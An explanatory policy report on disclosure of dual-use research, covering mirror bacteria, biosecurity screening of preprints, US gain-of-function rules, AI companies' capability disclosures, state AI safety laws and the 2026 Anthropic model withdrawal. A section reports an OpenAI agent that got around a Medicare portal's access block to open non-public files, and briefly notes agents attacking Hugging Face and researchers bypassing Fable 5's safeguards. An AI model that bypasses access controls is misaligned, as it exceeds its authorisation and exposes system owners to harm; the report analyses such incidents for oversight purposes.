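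So far the warning has led mostly to meetings, proposals and a US ban on government funding for creating mirror organisms. The UN secretary-general's scientific advisers issued their own warning in 2026, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September. In October three researchers proposed using fluorescent dyes to detect mirror cells, but according to News Maven's *Would you know how to distinguish a “mirror” cell*, nobody has yet shown that the method works for this purpose.

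It is too early to call the warning a success, because nobody expected a mirror bacterium by 2026 even without it. But the scientists avoided the worst problem of the bird flu dispute, because they spoke up before any laboratory had a finished paper to defend and while governments still had time to agree on limits.

### Why review at publication comes too late

The bird flu board was able to review two papers before they were published. But many biologists now post a preprint, a version of a paper that anyone can read before a journal has reviewed it, so the work is already public by the time an editor asks for changes.

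Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68 per cent of preprint servers screened papers in some way before posting them. In 2022 they compared the published policies of three large servers. medRxiv, which handles medical research, screened explicitly for dual-use studies. It had turned away work on pathogens that could cause pandemics, but it began accepting studies of the COVID-19 virus because other scientists needed them quickly. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screened for biosecurity risks without explaining publicly what counted as one. The policy of arXiv, used mostly by physicists and computer scientists, didn't mention such risks, and an author rejected by one server can try another.

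Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material appears in preprints. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 for the names of dangerous pathogens, toxins and techniques, then took the 1,000 most recent of the 2,361 matches. A language model, GPT-4.1, scored each one three times on 17 criteria, from 0 to 5. The researchers flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion reached 3, which stood for clear indirect evidence of concern or partial direct evidence.

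| Reason for the flag | Preprints out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Any of the 17 criteria | 232 |
| Dual-use research of concern, such as making a pathogen more harmful | 114 |
| Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | 142 |
| Sensitive technical detail, such as production methods | 53 |
| All three groups of criteria | 13 |

The 23 per cent in the first row is a share of the biology preprints that the researchers had already selected for worrying words, not of all biology preprints. If the other 1,361 papers are similar and the word search missed nothing, the model would flag about 1 per cent of the whole collection. That is a far higher share than the 28 in 74,000 that Nature's publisher picked out. Either editors overlook many worrying papers or the model flags many harmless ones. We can't tell which from the study, because experts did not check the scores on a large scale.

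The scores are not very reliable. GPT-4.1's three runs did not agree closely enough on any criterion to meet the usual standard for firm conclusions, and on nine of the 17 they missed even the lower standard for exploratory work. A second model gave the screened papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Several criteria also have different names in different parts of the paper, so it is hard to know which results are reliable. Control papers from outside the selection scored close to zero, which suggests that a model can recognise papers about pathogens, but picking out the dangerous ones is harder.

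Sharma and colleagues read only titles and abstracts, not the methods sections, which normally contain the most useful detail. They accept that a flagged preprint isn't necessarily dangerous. One of their examples, a study of a bat coronavirus, also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so relying on journals wouldn't necessarily have kept it back. They released their scored dataset so others could check the work, though a list of preprints sorted by how alarming they look may be an attention hazard too.

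The study therefore gives a poor estimate of how many dangerous preprints exist, but it does support the claim that scientists regularly post work on sensitive subjects before any journal has considered it. Among other things, Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors declare dual-use content when they post a preprint, and that applicants for high-risk grants assess the danger beforehand.

Smith and Kamradt-Scott had already argued in 2014 that funding is a better point for review than publication. Scientists share their results in many forms while they work, but most need money before they start, and a project is easier to change before there are results to suppress. The burden of review also looked small. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had more than 50,000 projects at the time. Fewer than 800 involved a pathogen or toxin covered by the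 government's rules, and reviewers judged 10 of those to be dual-use research of concern.

The number was low partly because the rules covered only 15 pathogens and toxins. Mousepox virus was not among them, so the rules would have missed the experiment that had raised the alarm. *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) argues that such lists direct attention to dangers officials already know about, while new ones are likely to appear elsewhere. It describes researchers at a drug company who had worked on Ebola and nerve toxins but never considered how others might misuse their AI models until they were invited to speak at a security conference.

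### US policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the existing rules. An updated version of those rules had been due to take effect the next day. The office took more than 14 months, and in July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which replaced the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

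The new policy replaces the list with criteria based on the possible consequences of the research. It prohibits federal funding for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as weakening the effect of a vaccine or changing which species the agent infects, if the work could also do serious harm to society. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson, a critic of such experiments, interprets this as a ban on the kind of work that Fouchier and Kawaoka did. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms.

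The definition of serious harm also mentions information hazards, so a reviewer could apparently object to an experiment partly because of what readers would learn from its results. The policy doesn't explain how to judge this.

| Who | What they have to do |
|---|---|
| Lead researcher | State in writing whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research |
| University or company | Certify that statement, and have a group of at least five people with relevant expertise weigh the risks and benefits of doubtful projects |
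| Funding agency | Check the statement and send doubtful projects to a central review body |
| Central review body | Recommend a decision, if possible within 90 days, and check up to a quarter of the statements that found no danger |
| Funding agency | Decide whether to fund the project |

The central review body resembles the independent authority that Miller and Selgelid described. Its members are to include biologists, ethicists and specialists in public health, law enforcement and national security. Intelligence agencies will be able to share what they know, which could help with questions such as who has smallpox. But the body does not seem very independent, because the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision, and the White House must approve every agency's plan to carry out the policy.

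Researchers must also watch for unexpected results, since the mousepox team found a way around a vaccine without looking for one. A scientist whose federally funded project may have crossed into restricted research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose federal funding for up to five years. This penalty gives scientists a strong reason to report, but some may avoid any subject where an unexpected result is possible.

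The policy leaves publication largely to scientists and journals. A research plan can require warning a journal before submitting a paper, and editors "could consider" a stricter review of sensitive manuscripts. The policy has no specific rule for preprints. The ban also doesn't cover purely computational work unless it involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government chose to monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

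In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director defended the prohibition by saying that such research can endanger American lives. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to deal with infectious diseases and future outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the society's chief strategy officer said the country should spend more on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, and under a footnote, reviewers should weigh benefits for medicine against possible harm. How much research the policy stops will depend on how strictly reviewers read its definition.

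The ban also applies only to federally funded research, and the government says it would need new legislation to end such research at all US institutions. Universities that take federal funds for biology must report annually on any privately funded work of this kind, but companies that take no such funds are only encouraged to follow similar procedures.

Much of the system still had to be built in early October 2026. The policy gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. It gives two deadlines for their detailed guidance, 120 days in one place and 180 in another, and NIH is working to the shorter one, 17 November. Until both the body and the guidance exist, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps on hold every project the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous, including any that the reviewers may later find harmless.

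## What do AI companies tell governments and the public about dangerous capabilities?

A biologist who finds something dangerous usually wants to publish it, but an AI company that finds its new model could help attackers usually wants to sell the model and may prefer to say little about the danger. However, a frightening result can also be good advertising. The company normally finds out about the danger before anyone else, because outsiders can't use the model until the company lets them.

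### How a company finds out, and what it publishes

Much of what a company knows about its models' dangerous capabilities comes from tests. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues list the main kinds in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. Some are automated, such as multiple-choice questions about virology. In red-teaming, people or other models try to get harmful answers out of the model. In uplift trials, researchers give two groups of people the same task and let only one group use the model.

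Companies also learn from how customers use their models. They may notice a customer who keeps asking about nerve agents and rewords the question whenever the model refuses. Companies can use tests and customers' questions to learn what a model can do and what people want from it, but not whether an attack would have succeeded.

Companies tell the public about dangerous capabilities mainly through system cards, reports published with new models that describe their tests and safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

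Those two statements tell the public that a danger exists and give a rough idea of its size. They leave a wide gap between "significant" help and the threshold, and only the tests could show where in that gap the model falls. A card can give more or less of that evidence. For an invented model, a cautious company might divide it like this:

| | Biological risk | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The model has not crossed the company's threshold for new weapons | The model can find and exploit flaws in common software |
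| Summarised | Novices scored 40% on a planning test with the model and 20% without it | The model completed 12 of 20 simulated attacks, and an outside tester took part |
| Left out | The test questions, the model's best answers and the prompts that got round its safeguards | The unrepaired flaws and the working attack code |

The last row contains the method, so there are good reasons to leave it out. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether the biology test was hard or whether the testers tried seriously to make the model misbehave. The error about botulinum toxin H lasted two years for a similar reason.

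Pannu and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no common approach to testing models for biological risk. The few published studies tested for different risks and made different assumptions about which threats mattered, so reassuring results from two companies may not mean the same thing.

### What the company cannot measure

Some of the most important capability thresholds depend on facts that the company doesn't have. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) quotes one that a model would cross if it gave substantial uplift to the weapons development of "moderately resourced state programs". To measure that uplift, a company needs to know the chance of success with and without the model. For novices, it can estimate both in a trial with volunteers. For a state weapons programme, it has to guess the chance without the model. The model could add at most 30 percentage points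 if the programme already had a 70 per cent chance of success, but up to 90 if the programme was stuck at 10 per cent. Intelligence agencies may know which figure is closer to the truth, but they classify that information. A company that announces its model is below such a threshold is therefore making a claim partly about foreign weapons programmes.

Companies face the same problem when they monitor customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has flagged 10,000 accounts for alarming questions about biology. Ten belong to people planning an attack, and the other 9,990 belong to students, novelists and researchers. A flagged account picked at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of belonging to an attacker.

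Now suppose an intelligence agency knows of a pattern in how a particular group works. The pattern appears in nine of the 10 attackers' accounts and in about 100 of the others, or 1 per cent. If the agency shares the pattern with the company, the company can investigate about 109 accounts instead of 10,000, and the agency never has to see a customer's name. But about 92 per cent of those accounts would belong to innocent people, which is a reason not to pass the whole list to the police.

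Governments may know a good deal about attackers but little about AI models. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the largest models to the Commerce Department. The order set a much lower reporting threshold, 10²³ computing operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Pannu and colleagues, developers have since built genome models that exceed that threshold.

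A 2024 memorandum told the Defense Department to develop classified tests of whether AI models could help cause deliberate biological threats. Hersman writes that companies can warn the authorities through CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, or through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Companies share information with these bodies voluntarily, and the existing channels don't provide the security clearances and secure computers needed to discuss classified intelligence.

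### What the law makes public

Three American states and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to disclose some of what they know. California acted first, with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. New York's legislature followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois's governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

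The EU's rules are in its AI Act. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) or in another way. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
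| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| What the public gets | The company's safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report each year | Under the code, summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where the public needs them for assessing or reducing the risk |
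| What only officials get | Incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | The same | The same | The full framework and model reports, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on the same test | "Without undue delay" |

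Once EU enforcement begins, on the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can demand information or access to a model, and can order a company to recall one. Officials who receive documents under the AI Act must keep trade secrets and security information confidential. The code lets companies remove sensitive commercial details, and anything that would weaken their safeguards, from the public summaries.

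The three states use almost identical wording on redaction. A company may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version for five years. This is better than Britain's risk register, which doesn't explain each omission. But the company decides what to redact, and no official has to approve its decision before publication.

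A company that redacts too much runs some risk, because all three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. In New York and Illinois, a large company that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The laws' main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, some of which could pay such a penalty without much difficulty.

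The public can't obtain incident reports or summaries of internal risks through freedom-of-information requests in any of the three states. Instead, officials will produce a yearly report of anonymous, combined figures and either publish it or send it to legislators, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If only four or five companies file reports, readers may learn very little about any of them from the combined figures. In California, officials can pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

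Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit every year. The Daily Herald reports that no other state had done this, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The auditor may read everything without redactions, but the company can require that this happen on its premises and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask to see the report, but the company may redact their copy too. The audit covers whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, so a company could pass even if its framework set a threshold that was too high.

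### Dangers the laws leave out

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. To qualify, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a model helped a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the incident might not count, even if many patients died, because a person was in charge.

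The definition also excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in "a substantially similar form". This exclusion seems sensible for a model that repeats a textbook, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that combines public facts that nobody has published together.

Specialised biological models mostly fall outside these laws. The state laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the threshold in Biden's order for biological models. Pannu and colleagues report that the EU also excludes models used only for scientific research. They found no published outside assessment of the biosecurity risks of models trained on biological sequences or structures, although more than 100 people, many of them academics who develop such models, had promised to evaluate their systems before release.

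The timing of disclosure leaves another gap. A company does not have to publish its summary until it makes a new model available to others. While the company is still using the model internally, perhaps with fewer safeguards, the public sees only the general framework, and state officials receive the specific assessments in confidence. The first widely reported case of an AI agent breaking into a government website involved a model still in internal use.

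### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the block and opened both public and non-public files.

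OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through its records. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the company began a wide review of what its models had been doing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the following dates, except that of the announcement, from emails and text messages later tabled in the Australian parliament.

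| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
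| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

The damage appears to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

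The delay was more serious because the flaw stayed open for at least 12 weeks, and someone with worse intentions could have used it. For at least 29 days of that time, OpenAI knew what its agent had done and the portal's owner did not. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also ordered investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

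OpenAI reported the flaw much as an independent researcher would, by emailing an address that Services Australia provides for tips from the public and describing a "security vulnerability". The email explained that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read internal files, and the company offered evidence. But an independent researcher gains credit by reporting a flaw quickly, while OpenAI risked embarrassment and perhaps an investigation. The size of the review, which covered billions of agent runs, may explain some of the delay, but outsiders cannot easily tell careful checking from reluctance.

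Government staff also worried, while preparing their response, that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. The warning took nine days to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Sending the email sooner would have helped less than it should have, because no one at Services Australia was watching for such a warning.

The new American laws probably wouldn't have required OpenAI to report this breach even if they had all been in force. They define a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. They also count a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but this agent got around the Australian government's controls. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it to state officials in California, New York or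 Illinois, but the reporting rules don't require a company to tell the owner of a computer that its model broke into.

### A classified centre for companies and agencies

Hersman's article proposes a standing body to replace such improvised exchanges. Hersman is a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI and a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. She wrote the article in July 2026, a few weeks after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily. She calls that episode a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went along because they had no shared account of the facts.

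Her AI Threat Fusion Center would pass secret information between agencies and companies. Agencies would tell companies how real attackers work, so that companies could design better tests and safeguards. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and new findings about what their models can do. The centre would combine this information, run classified tests of models, and judge whether releasing a particular dual-use dataset would be an information hazard.

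She would start with biology, where she thinks the gap is widest. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and governments already have ways to share unclassified warnings about them. Biological attacks are rare, so companies have few examples to learn from, and they have no established channel for getting the intelligence they would need.

Others have suggested parts of this. According to Hersman, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the federal government to name a single point for collecting information on AI risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues for sharing intelligence with developers, and the Center for a New American Security wants more sharing with the industry generally. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships with companies, including for threat intelligence and joint testing. Hersman criticises it for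 concentrating on cyber threats and relying on separate arrangements.

Companies now have legal reasons not to disclose dangerous capabilities. Export-control law can make it a crime to pass on information that would help someone build a weapon, even when a company is trying to warn others. Competition authorities may become suspicious when rivals share information. Hersman wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith, like the protection Congress gave in 2015 to companies that share cybersecurity warnings.

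She also proposes limits on the centre. Companies would not hand over identifiable user logs or proprietary information. The centre would have no role in collecting foreign intelligence or in domestic policing, and nobody could use what companies shared to punish them. Companies and agencies would govern it together. Her model for oversight is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines reports from several agencies under legal rules that protect Americans' information.

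#### Who would control it?

The companies would help govern the centre, share its costs and lend it staff, but they would also have a commercial interest in its conclusions. A company about to launch a model might play down a threat that would delay the launch, or stress one that mainly affected a rival's open-weight model. Officials hoping to work for one of the companies might not challenge it strongly. Under government control, agencies could exaggerate threats or use the centre to pressure a company they disliked. Joint control would let each side block the other, but the people exposed to the risks would have no representatives of their own, and Hersman says little about what the public would learn.

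The promise not to punish is the hardest part to judge. A company's lawyers would probably advise it to share as little as possible without such a promise, but a company that had one might report its own misconduct to the centre and then claim that regulators could not use the report. If OpenAI had told such a centre about the Medicare breach in August, intelligence officials in Washington would have known, but any protection for the company might have made it harder to hold OpenAI responsible. One solution would be to protect reports about attackers and customers but not reports about harm caused by the company's own systems. Companies would then share less about their accidents, so the law would also have to require them to report those.

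#### Foreign staff and allied governments

Hersman accepts that security clearances will come slowly and go only to American citizens. AI companies employ many people from other countries, and some of them may work on the safeguards that the intelligence is meant to improve. A cleared colleague might tell them to block a type of question without being able to say why. They could add the block but would struggle to judge how many legitimate researchers it would hinder, or whether a slightly different question would get past it.

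She proposes a small group of cleared experts, single secret briefings for others where necessary, and "tear lines", which separate a shareable summary from the secret part of a document. Agencies would also have to lower the classification of reports on a fixed timetable. This could work for a warning such as "watch for this pattern", but it would help less when the engineer needs to question the evidence. The engineer would see only the conclusion, as the virologists do when they receive an agency's estimate about smallpox.

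Allied governments would depend on the centre even more than the company's foreign employees would. Hersman thinks a fully international body would take too long to negotiate, so she prefers a network that builds on existing ties, such as those between CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. It could later expand to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Even these allies would have to get past American export controls, and she expects most other countries to fall further behind in what they know.

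Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, yet it learned about the Medicare breach from an email to a public inbox. An American centre could have passed the warning on sooner, but only if the company had reported the breach and American officials had agreed to share the information. Requiring the company to tell the owner of an affected system directly would have been simpler, and nobody would have needed a security clearance.

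## What happened when the US government kept its assessment of AI models secret?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a national security danger that officials did not describe in public. The dispute led Hersman to propose a standing centre for sharing secrets with companies. That summer the government also wrote a framework for reviewing powerful models, decided not to publish it, and told its testing centre to stop publishing results.

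### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so the company offered it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5, the public version, had filters meant to block dangerous requests. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

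On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company.

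The formal order arrived by letter at 5.21 p.m. It used export-control law, which limits what Americans may supply to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to tell which users were American, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

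Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The same day OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would release its new GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

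The department added that it "reserves the right to reevaluate", according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By then, members of Congress from both parties had asked what legal basis the order had, and a legal technology company had sued over it.

### How serious was the weakness?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models found the same flaws when it tested them, and that every model it tested, at least eight in all, could write the same code. If so, Amazon's findings showed almost no uplift, because an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

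Anthropic also argues that its filters have a wide safety margin. It designed them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a person who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's technique got into this margin but not past it.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and had dismissed the finding as isolated instead of fixing the fault or pausing access. An administration official said that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level.

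The official's point partly answers Anthropic's argument. A weaker model that reveals a simple flaw may be capable of little more, while Fable 5 had much greater abilities behind its filters. The dispute therefore depends on whether the technique, or some variation of it, could have given access to those more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says this technique did not, and the officials Axios quoted offered no evidence that it did.

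Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask an AI model. She came closest to being an independent reviewer, but Anthropic had given her the report, and she could judge only what was in it. She had no way to find out whether an intelligence agency knew of a hostile group already using the technique.

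The number of calls may have made the evidence look stronger than it was. If the other companies were repeating what they had heard about Amazon's finding, officials had one piece of evidence, not six. Counting it as six would be the same mistake that analysts made with Curveball's reports on Iraq. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one technique.

Several of the facts that matter most rest on Anthropic's word.

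| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers found a way round the safeguards | Axios' sources and Anthropic |
| Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before ordering it to | An administration official and a source at Anthropic |
| The 1 p.m. call set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details | A source at Anthropic |
| The letter gave no specific details, and the government offered only verbal evidence | Anthropic alone |
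| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic's own tests; Moussouris agreed only that the work was ordinary |
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong | Anthropic alone |

Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in making the fault look small, though its tests could still be right. Amazon had the report and could have contradicted Anthropic's account of it, but Amazon told Axios that it does not discuss its conversations with governments.

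### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump had signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, ten days before the shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires the Treasury to work with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse, which officials call GOLD EAGLE, is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. This could help when several people using AI find the same flaw at once, a problem Linux developers face.

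The order also requires a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. Officials must set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process covers only cyber abilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology without becoming a covered model.

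Finally, the order calls for officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The company can also help officials choose those partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

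That promise did not protect Anthropic, because officials used export-control law instead. Companies deciding whether to join the voluntary reviews now had to consider what might happen if they stayed out. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". Mondaq similarly wrote that participation might be close to compulsory in practice.

The order makes the benchmarking classified but does not require the framework to be classified. The later dispute was mostly about the framework.

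### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through it with invited companies and said they would not publish it.

Some of the framework's contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or the names of the trusted partners. In September, CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say which companies had taken part.

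Many of the critics accepted some secrecy. Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the government's policy, with a classified annex if necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the president to publish the framework, but they conceded in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it.

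Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, had already sued for the framework on 1 September. It had first asked four agencies for it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds. El-Mallawany (2026), in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, told the court that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied on 17 August without saying when it would produce anything. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains the group's concern that officials were choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

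The White House replied that parts of the evaluation had to stay secret and that national security tests might contain classified information. A spokesperson added that officials would not "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. But under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency needs a specific exemption to withhold an unclassified record that someone has requested.

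In mid-September the government released 132 pages, but it had blacked out almost everything except the names of two senior science officials (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework and the documents that gave its legal basis.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of these records. The refusal became public in early November, when The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and list of withheld records.

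| Withheld record | Pages | Grounds the government gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

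Only some of these grounds for secrecy concern attackers. Companies also want to keep their customer lists from competitors, and officials want to discuss drafts with their lawyers in private. Those are ordinary reasons for confidentiality, but they aren't evidence that publication would help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

When Protect Democracy asked for the legal basis, the government cited a draft order dated 24 May, which it withheld. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the final order is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The withheld draft may therefore contain little new except the discussion of legal authority, which is what Protect Democracy wanted to read.

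The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were evidently approving named customers while still writing the rules.

The national security exemption applies only to information that officials have properly classified. Proper classification is hard to reconcile with the meeting on 4 August, unless everyone there had a security clearance or the companies saw a different version. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy by early November.

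### When did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, might have been able to tell the public how serious Fable 5's weakness was. It tests models before release and used to publish some of its assessments, but the administration had told it to stop publishing them.

The US centre for AI safety stopped publishing in early June, by the 10th at the latest, before the government acted against Anthropic. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried on 10 June, reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing while they carried out the order signed the previous week. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* dates the halt to August, but this seems to be a misreading of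 Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, which says that Congress began asking about the halt in August.

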